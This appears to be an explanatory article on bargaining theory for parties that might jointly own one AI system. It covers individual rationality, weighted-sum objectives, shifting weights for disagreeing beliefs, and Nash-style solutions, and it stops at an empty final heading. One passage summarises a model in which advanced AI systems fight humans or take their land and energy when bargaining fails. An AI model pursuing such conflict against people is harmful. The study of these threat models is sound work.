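# When Parties Will Agree to a Shared AI Objective, and When One Holdout Can Block It

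## What does each party need before it will share an AI?

Parties with different goals, such as states, companies, smaller groups, individuals or other AI systems, can build one AI system together instead of each building their own. This joint AI acts for all its owners, so they must agree on a compromise objective, a goal or policy that combines what each of them wants. However fair the compromise, a party has no reason to agree to it unless it expects to do at least as well with the joint AI as without it. Game theorists call this requirement individual rationality.

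In *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, Critch (2017) imagines two nations, allies or adversaries, deciding whether to jointly deploy an extremely powerful AI system that would have to strike a balance when their wishes conflict. Critch argues that the question of whose values the system should serve is moot until both nations find joint ownership attractive enough to agree to it. Otherwise, they fall back on separate, competing systems. Similarly, a couple who cannot agree on how their household robot should handle conflicting orders may end up with two robots working against each other. Between states, the fallback could be an arms race that leaves each side less time to check that its systems are safe. Critch also expects parties to give up sooner when the bargaining is complicated, so a deal that would suit everyone can still fail.

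Parties that don't agree to share an AI system can often each run their own without harm. If those systems have little effect on outsiders, the parties lose only the gains they would have made by cooperating, according to *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024). Disagreement becomes dangerous when the systems could seriously harm other people, as in Critch's arms race.

The United States and China, the most obvious real pair of nations, are still far from joint ownership of an AI. In September 2026 they announced a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for discussing AI incidents (ChinaTechNews, *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). In November President Trump said that he and Xi Jinping had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI, though jacquesthibs found little further detail in China's record of the meeting (*Trump on superintelligence*, 2026). These measures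 leave each country with its own AI systems.

### Utility and the best alternative

A joint AI could go well or badly, and so could a race, so a party choosing between them is comparing gambles. Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, handled such comparisons with a numerical utility. Each prospect gets a number, higher for prospects the party prefers, and the number for a gamble is the average of the numbers for its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities:

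u(A with probability p, otherwise B) = p · u(A) + (1 − p) · u(B)

That average is the gamble's expected utility. The utility scale has no natural zero or unit, because multiplying all of a party's utilities by the same positive number, or adding the same number to all of them, doesn't change any of its choices. So it makes no sense to compare one party's 100 with another's.

Nash singled out the prospect in which the bargainers do not cooperate. Its payoffs, one per party, make up the disagreement point. Negotiators call the course of action behind each payoff the party's BATNA, or best alternative to a negotiated agreement. An outside option, in economics, is something a party can leave the talks to take. For a developer or a state that could share an AI, the most important alternative is usually building its own.

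With these terms, individual rationality is a short formula. Write π for the policy the joint AI would follow, EUᵢ(π) for party i's expected utility under it, and dᵢ for the utility of party i's best alternative. Then the deal must satisfy

EUᵢ(π) ≥ dᵢ for every party i.

Each party works out its side of the inequality from its own goals and beliefs. A government that thinks it would win a race easily has a high dᵢ in the talks, even if it is wrong.

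The bargaining range is the set of deals that every party prefers to its alternative, and it may be empty. Nash excluded that case by considering only situations in which both individuals could gain.

The formula above is the weak form of the condition, which allows a party to only match its alternative. The strict form replaces ≥ with >, so each party must do better. Roth (1977), in *Individual Rationality and Nash's Solution to the Bargaining Problem*, used the strict form and noted that the usual one is weak. The disagreement point itself satisfies the weak form, since it gives each party exactly its alternative. The strict form is more realistic because talks take time and money, and a party that would only match its alternative has no reason to spend either.

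### Two developers and a race

Suppose two developers, A and B, can each build an advanced AI. Each values a safe AI that serves only its own goals at 100, and values both a catastrophe and a safe AI that serves only its rival at 0. If they race, the risk of catastrophe is 40%. If the race ends safely, A has a 60% chance of having won and B has a 40% chance. Racing is therefore worth 0.6 × 0.6 × 100 = 36 to A and 0.6 × 0.4 × 100 = 24 to B, so the disagreement point is (36, 24).

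A joint AI built without the rush carries a 10% risk of catastrophe, so a developer would value it at 0.9 × 100 = 90 if it worked entirely on that developer's goals. If it devotes a share s of its effort to A's goals and the rest to B's, A expects 90s and B expects 90(1 − s). Racing is worth 36 to A and 24 to B. A therefore needs 90s ≥ 36, or at least 40% of the joint AI's effort, and B needs 90(1 − s) ≥ 24, or at least 26.7%. Together they need 66.7%, which leaves a third to bargain over, and any deal that gives A between 40% and 73.3% is acceptable to both. These percentages would stay the same if B measured its utility on a scale ten times as large, since both sides of B's inequality would grow tenfold.

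| Arrangement | Worth to A | Worth to B | Do both accept? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 36 | 24 | (the alternative) |
| Joint AI, half the effort each | 45 | 45 | Yes |
| Joint AI, 45% for A, 35% for B, 20% wasted | 40.5 | 31.5 | Yes |
| Joint AI that serves only A | 90 | 0 | No, B refuses |

The numbers are invented, and the example assumes that utility is linear in the share, so that half of the AI's effort is worth half as much as all of it. Real goals may not work that way. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) gives a cake-sharing example in which half a cake is worth 20 to each person and a whole one is worth 30. If the developers valued the AI's effort in the same proportion, an even split would be worth 60 to each, and agreement would be easier. All-or-nothing goals would make agreement harder. If half of the effort achieved only a quarter of what a developer wanted,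 an even split would be worth 22.5 to each, and both would rather race.

Critch makes the linear assumption exactly true by letting the machine draw a random number at the start and, depending on the result, follow one of two policies permanently. A joint AI that serves only A with probability s, and only B otherwise, is worth 90s to A and 90(1 − s) to B whatever the shape of their goals, because expected utility averages over lotteries. The two developers with all-or-nothing goals could toss a coin for the whole AI, giving each an expected value of 45. However, the loser would get nothing and might not accept the result.

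*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing is in nobody's interest, not even the likely winner's, because a race raises the risks for everyone and finishing first may not bring the decisive advantage that racers hope for. If the risk of catastrophe in a race were 60% instead of 40%, racing in the example would be worth only 24 to A and 16 to B. A would then accept as little as 26.7% of the joint AI, and B as little as 17.8%.

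A long lead has the opposite effect on the leader. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) models how states with unequal starting positions choose between joining an AI treaty and defecting. A state will stay out if it is confident enough of winning, values victory highly and sees little danger of doom, but on plausible values even a state with an 80% chance of winning may gain by joining. The model assumes a very equal treaty. If A would win 80% of the safe races in the two-developer example, racing is worth 48 to A, so A refuses an even split worth 45. But B's expected value from racing has dropped to 12, so B would still gain from a deal that gave A well over half.

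### Why an efficient deal can still fail

Economists call a deal Pareto optimal if no change could make one party better off without making another worse off. Critch assumes that the parties will look for a Pareto optimal policy for the joint AI. His main theorem shows that under such a policy, the AI's priorities must shift toward whichever party predicts better.

The policy "serve only A" is Pareto optimal because it gives A the full 90, and any change that helped B would take something from A. But B refuses it, since B gets 0 from it and 24 from racing. Critch uses the same case to show that Pareto optimality is not enough by itself, and lists the parties' BATNAs as the first problem for later work.

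Roth noted that neither condition implies the other. The third row of the table shows the reverse case, in which a fifth of the joint AI's effort goes to waste. The deal is therefore not Pareto optimal, but both developers still prefer it to racing.

Waste still matters because it leaves less room for agreement. In an interview with Daniel Filan, Critch said roughly that Pareto optimality is of interest because negotiators seldom know each other's BATNAs exactly. In his account, a plan that misses possible gains may turn out worse than one side's alternative, and that side may walk away when it would have accepted a better plan. The two developers need 66.7% of the joint AI's effort between them, so they can still agree if up to a third is wasted. If clumsy drafting wasted 35%, no division of the rest would satisfy both.

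B's refusal to let the joint AI serve only A also depends on B valuing a safe AI with A's goals at 0, which may be far too low. *New paper*, a summary of Critch's work by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Critch was then a researcher, holds that the gap between two groups' aligned superintelligences is small compared with the gap between either of them and a misaligned one. Suppose each developer values the other's safe AI at 50. Racing is now worth 48 to A and 42 to B, since the loser of a safe race still gets something. A joint AI that served only A would be worth 0.9 × 50 = 45 to B, so B would do better to accept this than to race. How much each party dislikes the other's goals, compared with how much it fears catastrophe, can matter more to whether they reach a deal than who is ahead.

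### When the comparison takes place

A party may compare the deal with its alternative at any of three stages: ex ante, before it knows its own situation; interim, when it knows its own but not the others'; or ex post, after the outcome is known. Garg, Narahari and Gujar, in *Foundations of Mechanism Design*, define a version of individual rationality for each stage. They write θᵢ for party i's type (what it privately knows about itself), f for the rule that turns everyone's types into an outcome, and, in slightly altered notation, wᵢ for what party i gets by withdrawing.

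- Ex ante: E[uᵢ(f(θ), θᵢ)] ≥ E[wᵢ(θᵢ)], with both averages taken over all the types that everyone might turn out to have.
- Interim: E[uᵢ(f(θ), θᵢ) | θᵢ] ≥ wᵢ(θᵢ) for each type that party i might have, averaging only over the others' types.
- Ex post: uᵢ(f(θ), θᵢ) ≥ wᵢ(θᵢ) for every combination of types.

The ex post condition implies the interim one, which implies the ex ante one, because a party that gains in every case also gains on average. The reverse does not hold, since a party can gain on average and still lose in some cases.

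Suppose A and B negotiate before either knows which of them will be the stronger racer. Each has an even chance of being the stronger, for whom racing is worth 36, or the weaker, for whom it is worth 24, so the expected value of racing is 30 for each. A contract that gives A a flat 38% of the joint AI is worth 34.2 to A, so A would sign. If A first learns that it is the stronger racer, racing is worth 36 to it, and it refuses the same contract. States and companies mostly know something about their own strength before they negotiate, so a proposal for a joint AI usually has to meet the interim form.

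The coin toss for the whole AI passes at that stage, where it is worth 45 to each developer, but fails ex post because the loser would go back to racing if it still could. Parties can also regret a deal because they were wrong about the facts. In the interview, Critch gives the example of a podcast guest who agrees to record on some software, trusting it with private conversations, and later finds that the trust was misplaced. Critch worries that people could sign up to a shared AI in the same way, each pleased with it given their own beliefs, and that some could be badly hurt when those beliefs prove false.

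Whether a decision rule counts as efficient depends on when one measures people's welfare and whether one allows for their incentives. Holmstrom and Myerson (1983), in *Efficient and Durable Decision Rules with Incomplete Information*, used these two distinctions to define six concepts of efficiency. They also constructed a case in which everyone would reject a decision rule that counts as efficient given those incentives.

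### Better off than what?

A deal is individually rational if each party does at least as well under it as it would if the talks failed. Failed talks can leave the parties much worse off than they were before there was anything to negotiate. Nash's paper avoids this difficulty because it covers only the simpler case in which neither individual can affect the other's well-being without consent. Rival AI developers can affect each other without consent, since each one's racing exposes the other to catastrophe.

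Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, distinguishes the no-interaction baseline from the disagreement point in bargaining between humanity and advanced AI systems. The baseline is how each side would fare if the other did not exist. The disagreement point is how each side fares if they fail to agree. In Mohseni's model, humans lose some fraction of what they had before AI if there is no agreement, for instance by fighting or by losing land and energy to the AI. Bargaining only protects humans from falling below that lower level, so they can accept a peaceful and efficient agreement and still be worse off than if the AI did not exist.

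The same thing can happen between A and B. Suppose each had a utility of 50 before advanced AI became possible. Neither can keep its 50 by staying out of the race, because the other would then build alone. Racing would give them 36 and 24, so both accept an even split of the joint AI at 45 each, which leaves both worse off than they were before. A pact under which nobody builds would restore their 50 each, if they could agree on one and enforce it. No division of the joint AI can give both developers 50, since each would need 55.6% of it.

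## Can a weighted sum of everyone's goals satisfy every party?

The standard way to combine several parties' goals is to give each party a weight and add up the weighted utilities. The economist John Harsanyi made the best-known argument for this method in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955). The paper is about the welfare of a society, but the same sum could serve as the compromise objective of a joint AI.

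Epstein and Segal (1992) set out Harsanyi's assumptions in *Quadratic Social Welfare Functions*. Every individual and the group rank gambles by expected utility, and the group is indifferent between two gambles whenever every individual is. These assumptions imply that the group's utility is a weighted sum of the individuals' utilities. Roughly, the indifference condition makes the group's ranking depend only on the individuals' expected utilities. Because the group also averages over outcomes as each individual does, it can only combine those numbers by weighting and adding them. If the group must also prefer any gamble that is better for someone and worse for nobody, all the weights can be positive. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023) points out that the weights are the same in every situation and for every policy.

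Harsanyi's assumptions leave out what each individual would get without the group. Parties considering a joint AI can refuse it, so their alternatives limit which weights will work. For the two developers A and B, the AI would choose the policy π that maximises

w · EU_A(π) + (1 − w) · EU_B(π),

where w is A's weight, between 0 and 1. Critch proves that a policy is Pareto optimal if and only if it maximises this sum for some choice of w. It might seem, then, that A and B only have to bargain over w.

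### Which weights both developers accept

Suppose the joint AI can serve one developer alone, which is worth 90 to that developer and nothing to the other, or divide its effort evenly. If the developers value its effort in the same proportion as the cake in the earlier example, the even split is worth 60 to each. With weight w on A's goals and 1 − w on B's, the weighted sum is 90w for serving only A, 90(1 − w) for serving only B and 60 for the even split, so the AI splits its effort when w is between 1/3 and 2/3. Outside that range it serves one developer alone, and the other would rather race, because racing is worth 36 to A and 24 to B.

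These limits depend on the units of utility. If B measured its utility on a scale ten times as large, an AI with equal weights would serve only B, because that scores 450 and the even split only 330. A's weight would have to lie between 83.3% and 95.2% to restore the even split. Treutlein makes the general point in a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum that maximising a sum of utilities may violate individual rationality, depending on how one scales the utilities.

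If the developers' utilities are linear in their shares, no choice of weights makes the AI prefer a compromise. Moving one percentage point of the AI's effort from B to A adds 0.9w to the sum and subtracts 0.9(1 − w), where w is A's weight. The AI therefore gives all its effort to A when w is above one-half and all of it to B when w is below one-half. At one-half, every division scores 45, so the sum doesn't favor a division that both developers accept over one that either would refuse.

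Critch calls this problem BATNA dominance. The efficient deals, plotted with A's payoff on one axis and B's on the other, form the Pareto frontier. Where the frontier has a corner, a range of weights can all pick out the same deal, as with the even split worth 60 to each. Where it is straight, one particular choice of weights picks out every deal on that segment, and some of those deals may be worth less to a party than its BATNA. The policy then has to produce a deal on the acceptable part of the segment, but the weights don't specify which part that is. Critch expects this to be the easiest of six open problems in negotiating over a shared AI.

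### Paperclips, staples and a coin

Wei Dai ran into the same difficulty when thinking about merging AIs. In a mailing list post, *trade or merge?*, Dai (2008) suggested that two AIs could cooperate by building a third AI to maximise a weighted average of their utility functions, then giving it everything they own. They would only have to check once, while building the new AI, that it has the agreed objective, whereas AIs that trade have to keep bargaining and enforcing contracts. Dai thought that a whole society of AIs might voluntarily merge into one for this reason.

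Less than two months later, Dai (2008), in *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers*, described two cases in which rational AIs would turn such a merger down. In one case, an AI's only goal is to turn the universe into paperclips, and another's is to turn it into staples. Each gets a utility of 1 if at least 60% of the accessible universe becomes its item, and 0 otherwise. At most one of them can succeed, and they could both fail, for instance by fighting a destructive war or converting half the universe each.

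Some invented probabilities make Dai's example easier to follow. Suppose a merged AI would succeed with probability 0.90 if it pursued paperclips and 0.88 if it pursued staples, and a war would leave each of the original AIs with a 0.3 chance. With equal weights, paperclips score 0.5 × 0.90 = 0.45 and staples score 0.5 × 0.88 = 0.44, so the merged AI always makes paperclips. That is worth 0.90 to the paperclip AI and nothing to the staple AI, which would rather fight for its 0.3 chance.

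A fair coin flip between the two goals would be worth 0.45 to the paperclip AI and 0.44 to the staple AI, so both would prefer it to war. But the merged AI wouldn't flip the coin, because flipping scores 0.445 in its weighted sum and paperclips score 0.45. As Dai notes, standard decision theory never ranks a lottery above its best outcome, because the value of a lottery is an average. Dai holds that the AI with the harder goal should demand close to a 50% chance of success, but how much it can demand depends on what war is worth to each AI. If war is worth 0.3 to each, both gain from any lottery that picks paperclips with a probability between 33.3% and 65.9%.

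The coin flip is Pareto optimal, so by Critch's lemma it must maximise the weighted sum for some weights. It does so when the paperclip AI has a weight of about 0.494 and the staple AI about 0.506. Pursuing either goal then scores 0.445, as does any lottery between them. Because of this tie, the merged AI has no reason to flip the coin rather than simply make paperclips. The tie is also fragile, because if the AI later found that its chance of success with staples was 0.89, it would make staples every time.

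Dai's example assumes that the AIs know their chances of success before they merge. If each instead thought it had an even chance of having the easier goal, a merged AI with equal weights would give each an expected payoff of 0.5 × 0.90 = 0.45, and both would agree to build it. Both AIs can therefore accept the weighted sum ex ante, even though the staple AI would reject it at the interim stage, once it knows that its goal is harder.

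### A lottery fixed in advance, or a curved objective

The simplest remedy is to hold the lottery before giving the merged AI a goal. The parties agree on the odds, draw a winner and build an AI that serves only that winner. The random draw that Critch builds into the machine has the same effect. The AI never has to prefer a lottery to a certain outcome, because the parties have already chosen the lottery.

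Economists had debated the fairness of such lotteries long before. Epstein and Segal retell an example by the economist Peter Diamond, in which a government has one indivisible good to give to one of two identical people. If the government weights them equally, Harsanyi's sum ranks a coin toss no higher than handing the good to one of them, though many people would think the toss fairer. According to Segal, in *Randomization and Fairness*, Harsanyi objected that a lottery doesn't make anyone more equal, since one person still ends up with everything, and that nobody has to accept the result of the toss. The objection about equality matters less in a negotiation, because the staple AI accepts the lottery if 0.44 is better than 0.3, whether or not the result is fair. But the parties do need to know that everyone will accept the result, since whoever loses would gain by ignoring it.

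An alternative is to give the AI an objective that favours mixtures. Epstein and Segal drop the assumption that the group ranks gambles by expected utility. They instead require that when the group ranks two options equally but its members disagree about them, the group strictly prefers a coin toss between the two to either one. This requirement and a few milder conditions make the group's objective a quadratic function of the individuals' expected utilities, curved so that it favours compromise.

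If x and y are the expected utilities of the paperclip and staple AIs, a simple objective of this kind is x + y + cxy, where the positive number c sets the amount of curvature. At c = 0, this is the sum with equal weights. At c = 0.1, the best policy is to make paperclips with a probability of 62.6%, which gives the paperclip AI 0.564 and the staple AI 0.329, so both accept. At c = 0.05, the probability of paperclips rises to 75.3%, and the staple AI gets 0.218, which is worse than war. A small amount of curvature can be enough, but the parties need to know one another's alternatives to work out how much they need.

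An AI with a curved objective also has to stick to the result of its lottery. At c = 0.1, the best lottery scores 0.911, while making paperclips for certain scores 0.90 and making staples for certain scores 0.88. If the AI reapplied its objective after each draw, it would always prefer to draw again and would never make anything.

Critch suggests keeping the objective and slightly changing the parties' utility functions, which could curve each flat face of the frontier. Each choice of weights would then lead to a single deal, and the parties would lose only a tiny amount of utility. Critch leaves the form of the adjustment, and any proof that it works, to later research.

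### When the parties disagree about the facts

So far we have assumed that the parties agree on how likely each outcome is. Mongin and Pivato (2018), in *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty*, follow economists in calling this situation risk, as in roulette. They reserve "uncertainty" for cases like betting on horses, where people form their own probabilities and typically disagree. Harsanyi's theorem holds under risk but doesn't extend to uncertainty. States and companies deciding whether to share an AI face uncertainty, since they disagree about who would win an AI race and how dangerous it would be.

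Dai's other example shows how different beliefs can stop a merger. Two AIs find a safe with a combination lock, and each attempt to open it costs $1. Each AI values the contents at 3 and the best other use of $1 at 2. Each is 90% sure it has guessed the combination, but their guesses differ. On its own, each AI would try its guess, with an expected value of 0.9 × 3 = 2.7. A merged AI with the average of their beliefs would give each guess a 45% chance, so trying one would be worth 0.45 × 3 = 1.35. It would spend the money on something else, and since the AIs can foresee this, they refuse to merge.

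Dai's original merger proposal called for averaging the AIs' beliefs as well as their utilities, and averaging the beliefs causes the problem here. If the merged AI instead judged each guess by the beliefs of the AI that made it, it would try both guesses.

Even an AI that keeps the parties' beliefs separate can be unattractive to them, as an example from Critch and Russell shows. Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake between them. Each values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Neither cares about the cake's colour, but Alice is 90% sure it will be red, and Bob 90% sure it will be green. The robot will see the cake before dividing it.

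Suppose the robot gives Alice the whole cake if it is red and Bob the whole cake if it is green. Alice expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, and Bob also expects 27 by his own beliefs. This policy works as a bet on the colour, and both prefer it to an even split, which is worth 20 to each.

Suppose instead that the robot looks at the cake and then maximises a sum with fixed weights, r for Alice and 1 − r for Bob. After it looks, the colour makes no difference to the sum, because it doesn't affect how much either of them enjoys the cake. If r is between 1/3 and 2/3, the robot always splits the cake. If r is below 1/3, Bob always gets all of it. At r = 1/3, the robot is indifferent between splitting the cake and giving it all to Bob. It might use the colour to break the tie, but Alice still can't expect more than 20. The same holds in reverse for Bob when r is 2/3 or more. So with any fixed weights, at least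 one of them has an expected value of at most 20.

Suppose that Alice and Bob could each get something worth 24 without the robot.

| How the robot divides the cake | Alice expects | Bob expects | Do both accept? |
|---|---|---|---|
| All to Alice if red, all to Bob if green | 27 | 27 | Yes |
| Fixed weights, r between 1/3 and 2/3: half each | 20 | 20 | No, both refuse |
| Fixed weights, r below 1/3: all to Bob | 0 | 30 | No, Alice refuses |
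| Fixed weights, r = 1/3: half each if red, all to Bob if green | 18 | 29 | No, Alice refuses |
| Coin toss for the whole cake | 15 | 15 | No, both refuse |

The bet is the only arrangement in the table that both Alice and Bob would accept. The same result holds whenever both alternatives are worth more than 20 and less than 27, not only at 24. Any robot with fixed weights gives at least one of them 20 or less, so they won't both accept it, but they will both accept the betting robot. A coin toss made the merger of the paperclip and staple AIs work, but it doesn't work here because no lottery that ignores the colour can give both people more than 20.

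A bet like this can still look like a mistake to an outsider. The even split produces a total utility of 40, while the bet always produces 30, because one person gets the whole cake. Anyone who applied a single set of probabilities to both people would conclude that at least one of them should expect less from the bet than from the split. Someone who thought red and green equally likely, for example, would expect only 15 for each. Mongin and Pivato describe a general conflict in which a group whose members assign different probabilities can't in general both follow their unanimous preferences between gambles and judge those gambles consistently by its own probabilities. Individual rationality favors following the unanimous preferences, because Alice and Bob will each use their own beliefs to decide whether to accept.

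### How the weights must shift

The cake example is consistent with Critch's lemma, because the lemma applies to whole policies, which each person judges in advance by their own beliefs. Judged in this way, with equal weights, the bet scores 27 and the even split scores 20. The trouble comes from applying the same weights again after the robot has seen the cake. Critch's main theorem, which Critch and Russell also prove, gives the weights that a robot should use at each step if it is to carry out the best overall policy. A policy is Pareto optimal if and only if, for some starting weights w₁ and w₂, it always picks the next action α that maximises

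w₁ · P₁(o | do(a)) · E₁[U₁ | o, a, α] + w₂ · P₂(o | do(a)) · E₂[U₂ | o, a, α].

Here o stands for everything the AI has observed so far and a for the actions it has already taken. P₁(o | do(a)) is the probability that party 1 assigned to those observations, assuming that the AI took those actions. E₁[U₁ | o, a, α] is the utility that party 1 would now expect if the AI took action α and then continued with the same policy. The terms for party 2 are defined in the same way. One can compute the policy by working backwards from the last step.

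The AI must judge how well an action serves each party by that party's own beliefs. It must also multiply each party's starting weight by the probability that party assigned to what the AI has seen, so influence moves to the party that predicts better.

If Alice and Bob start with equal weights and the cake is red, Alice's weight becomes 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and Bob's becomes 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. Alice now has 90% of the total weight, which is above two-thirds, so the robot gives her the whole cake. If the cake is green, the robot gives it all to Bob.

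The proof treats the starting weights as probabilities. In the proof, a weighted coin tossed at the start decides both whose beliefs about the world are correct and whose utility counts, but the AI can't see how it landed. An ordinary AI that maximised expected utility would use its observations to update its probabilities for the coin's result, and these updated probabilities are the shifting weights. If the parties have the same beliefs, they give the same probability to everything the AI sees, so the ratio between their weights never changes and the result is Harsanyi's formula.

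The theorem doesn't account for the parties' alternatives, so they still have to choose suitable starting weights. In the cake example, the robot carries out the bet whenever Alice starts with between 18.2% and 81.8% of the weight. If she started with 90%, she would get the whole cake if it was red and half of it if it was green. Alice would then expect 29 and Bob 18, and Bob would refuse because his alternative is worth 24. Shifting enough weight to Bob would create a deal that both can accept, but they would have to bargain over the weights.

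Critch also assumes that the parties know each other's beliefs and still disagree after taking them into account. If Alice knew that Bob had already glimpsed the cake, she would take his confidence as a sign that it was probably green, and she would no longer want the bet. She might offer Bob some of her weight in exchange for what he knew. A disagreement based on private information may therefore disappear during the talks, along with the gains from betting on it. A party might also lie about its beliefs to get a better deal.

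### An experiment on a frozen lake

Desai, Critch and Russell (2018), in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, built a simple agent with shifting weights and tested it on a simulated frozen lake, a grid with two kinds of goal square. One party wanted the agent to reach goal 1 and believed that the ice wasn't slippery, so every move would succeed. The other wanted it to reach goal 2 and believed that each move had a 20% chance of failing and sending the agent to the wrong neighbouring square. The researchers computed a single policy for the agent and ran it in two worlds, one matching each party's beliefs.

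When the ice wasn't slippery, the agent first headed for goal 2. The first principal had given each successful move a probability of 1 and the second had given it 0.8, so each success raised the first principal's weight relative to the second's by a factor of 1.25. After eight successful moves in a row, that relative weight had grown by a factor of 1.25⁸, or about 6. At frame 9 the agent turned towards goal 1.

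On slippery ice, the agent's first move went wrong. The first principal had assigned that outcome zero probability, so that principal's weight immediately fell to zero and the agent went to goal 2. No later observation could have restored the principal's influence, because zero multiplied by any number is still zero. A party that considers an event impossible can therefore lose all influence over a shared AI if that event happens once.

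Because a losing party might be tempted to stop cooperating, Desai and colleagues also estimated how much reward the losing principal would still expect at each stage. From each position the agent reached, they ran 100 simulations in the world the losing principal believed in. On the ice that wasn't slippery, the second principal still expected a good chance of success until frame 9, when its expected reward began to fall sharply. On the slippery ice, the first principal saw after one move that the agent would never reach goal 1.

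The agent behaved as the theorem predicts, but the experiment didn't test whether anyone would agree to build it, since the principals had no alternatives to compare it with. The conference referees for *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* also thought the test was too simple. The lake had very few states and the agent could always see where it was, but the theory also covers agents that see only part of their surroundings. One referee pointed out that real parties may be unable or unwilling to describe their beliefs precisely enough for an AI to use them. The same referee doubted that people would insist on Pareto optimality, because they often choose a fairer deal over an efficient one that favours the other side.

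## How do a party's alternatives affect its share?

Both developers can accept any deal that gives A between 40% and 73.3% of the joint AI's effort, and the weighted sum didn't determine which of these deals to select. Bargaining theory provides a way to select one by comparing how much each party would gain over its alternative.

### Nash's solution and a rival to it

In his 1950 paper, Nash proposed the deal that maximises the product of the two parties' gains,

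(EU_A(π) − d_A) · (EU_B(π) − d_B),

among the deals that leave neither party below its disagreement payoff. If A gets x from the joint AI, B gets 90 − x, so the product is (x − 36)(66 − x). It is largest at x = 51, halfway between 36 and 66. A therefore gets 51 and B gets 39, which takes 56.7% of the AI's effort for A. Each gains 15 over racing, and the product is 225. An even split would give them gains of 9 and 21, with a product of only 189.

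Measuring B's utility on a scale ten times as large would multiply every product by ten and leave the best deal unchanged. Unlike the weighted sum, Nash's solution therefore doesn't depend on the units used to measure each party's utility.

Nash showed that only this solution meets four conditions. The deal must be Pareto optimal, it must not depend on the scale of anyone's utility, and it must treat the parties alike if their situations are alike. If the parties would choose a deal from a large set, they must also choose it from any smaller set that still contains it, as long as the disagreement point stays the same. The first three conditions are enough to determine the deal between A and B. Each could gain at most 30 over racing, and for every unit one gains, the other loses one. Their situations are therefore alike when measured from the disagreement point, so they split the 30 equally.

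The fourth condition matters when the frontier isn't straight. In 1975, Kalai and Smorodinsky replaced it with the requirement that a party should never lose when the set of possible deals expands in its favour. Under their solution, each party gets the same fraction of the largest gain it could have had without pushing the other below its alternative. A and B could each gain at most 30, so they again get 51 and 39.

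The two solutions differ if the developers value the AI's effort like the cake, with an even split worth 60 to each and sole control worth 90. Nash's solution is then the even split, which gives A a gain of 24 out of a possible 42 (57%) and B a gain of 36 out of a possible 48 (75%). Kalai and Smorodinsky's solution raises A to 62.7 and lowers B to 54.5, so each gets 63.6% of its largest possible gain. The developers could carry it out with a lottery that gives A sole control 9.1% of the time and otherwise splits the AI's effort evenly.

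With the straight frontier, A's payoff under either solution is 45 plus half the amount by which A's alternative exceeds B's. So A gains half a unit for each unit that its own alternative improves or B's worsens.

### Disagreement points and outside options

Nash's formula needs a single disagreement payoff for each party, but talks can fail in several ways. To find the right payoff, economists model the bargaining itself. *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining* (Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein, 1989) surveys models in which the parties take turns making offers. Suppose A proposes a division of 90, and B either accepts it or makes a counter-offer after a delay, with no limit on the number of rounds. If each delay cuts the value of a deal by 10%, B will accept anything worth at least 90% of what it could get by making the next offer. Only one division is then stable: A asks for 47.4 and B accepts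 42.6, which is 90% of 47.4. As the delay shrinks toward zero, the advantage of going first disappears and each party's share approaches 45.

That calculation leaves out the payoffs from racing. Whether it should include them depends on what pushes the parties to settle. In *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling*, Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky (1986) compared impatience with the risk that negotiations will break down. As either pressure becomes very small, the outcome approaches a Nash solution, but the two cases have different disagreement points.

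If A and B don't mind waiting, but every refusal carries a small risk that a leak or a change of government will end the talks and start a race, the disagreement point is the race, and they settle on 51 and 39. If the talks never collapse by themselves but A and B do mind waiting, the disagreement point is the value of an endless deadlock. If that value is zero for both developers and they are equally patient, they settle on 45 each.

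Racing is still possible in the second case, but now it is an outside option. A could threaten to leave and race for 36, but B has no reason to believe the threat, because A would get 45 by staying. Economists call this the outside option principle: an outside option affects the deal only if it is worth more than its owner would get by staying.

Suppose A's alternative improves to 54 while B's stays at 24. A would now rather leave than accept 45, so B has to offer 54, but no more, and keeps 36. If 54 were A's disagreement payoff instead, A would get 54 plus half of the remaining gains, for a total of 60, and B would get 30.

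| Alternatives | What presses the parties to settle | A gets | B gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36 and 24 | Risk that the talks collapse into a race | 51 | 39 |
| 36 and 24 | Cost of delay, with either free to leave | 45 | 45 |
| 54 and 24 | Risk that the talks collapse into a race | 60 | 30 |
| 54 and 24 | Cost of delay, with either free to leave | 54 | 36 |

Real talks probably involve both impatience and a risk of breakdown. Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein's formula then puts the disagreement point between the parties' payoffs in a deadlock and their payoffs after a breakdown. If the chance of a breakdown per month equals the monthly discount rate, the original alternatives count at half their value, 18 and 12, and the developers settle on 48 and 42.

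Patience can matter more than either developer's alternative. When the parties lose only from delay, each one's share depends on how its discount rate compares with the other's. If A's rate were half of B's, A would get two-thirds of the total, or 60, even if its chances in a race were no better. A developer that is running out of money may therefore get a poor deal even if its technology is good.

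Each party's share also depends on what the parties do during the talks. In wage bargaining during a strike, according to the same survey, the disagreement point should be what each side gets while the strike lasts. Developers that keep building their own systems while they negotiate are in effect already racing, so 36 and 24 would be closer to their true disagreement point. If they stopped work until they had a deal, the race would become an outside option, and B's weaker position would reduce its share by less. So A would have a reason to oppose a pause during the talks, even if it wanted a deal.

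These results depend on small details of the procedure. The outside option principle holds if a party can leave only after hearing and refusing an offer. If a party can also leave after the other side refuses its offer, it can present that offer as final, and the other side believes it in some equilibria but not in others. Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein also found it worrying that Harsanyi and the economist Reinhard Selten had reached very different conclusions about outside options using a somewhat different model.

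With three parties, the prediction can fail. In an example by the economist Avner Shaked, three players take turns proposing a division that takes effect only if the other two accept it. If a round of delay reduces the deal's value to them by no more than half, any division can be an equilibrium, even one that gives a single player everything. A player who proposes a different division fails, because one of the others expects to get everything by refusing. Three or more owners of a joint AI may therefore need to agree on a bargaining procedure before anyone can predict its objective.

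### Do people bargain this way?

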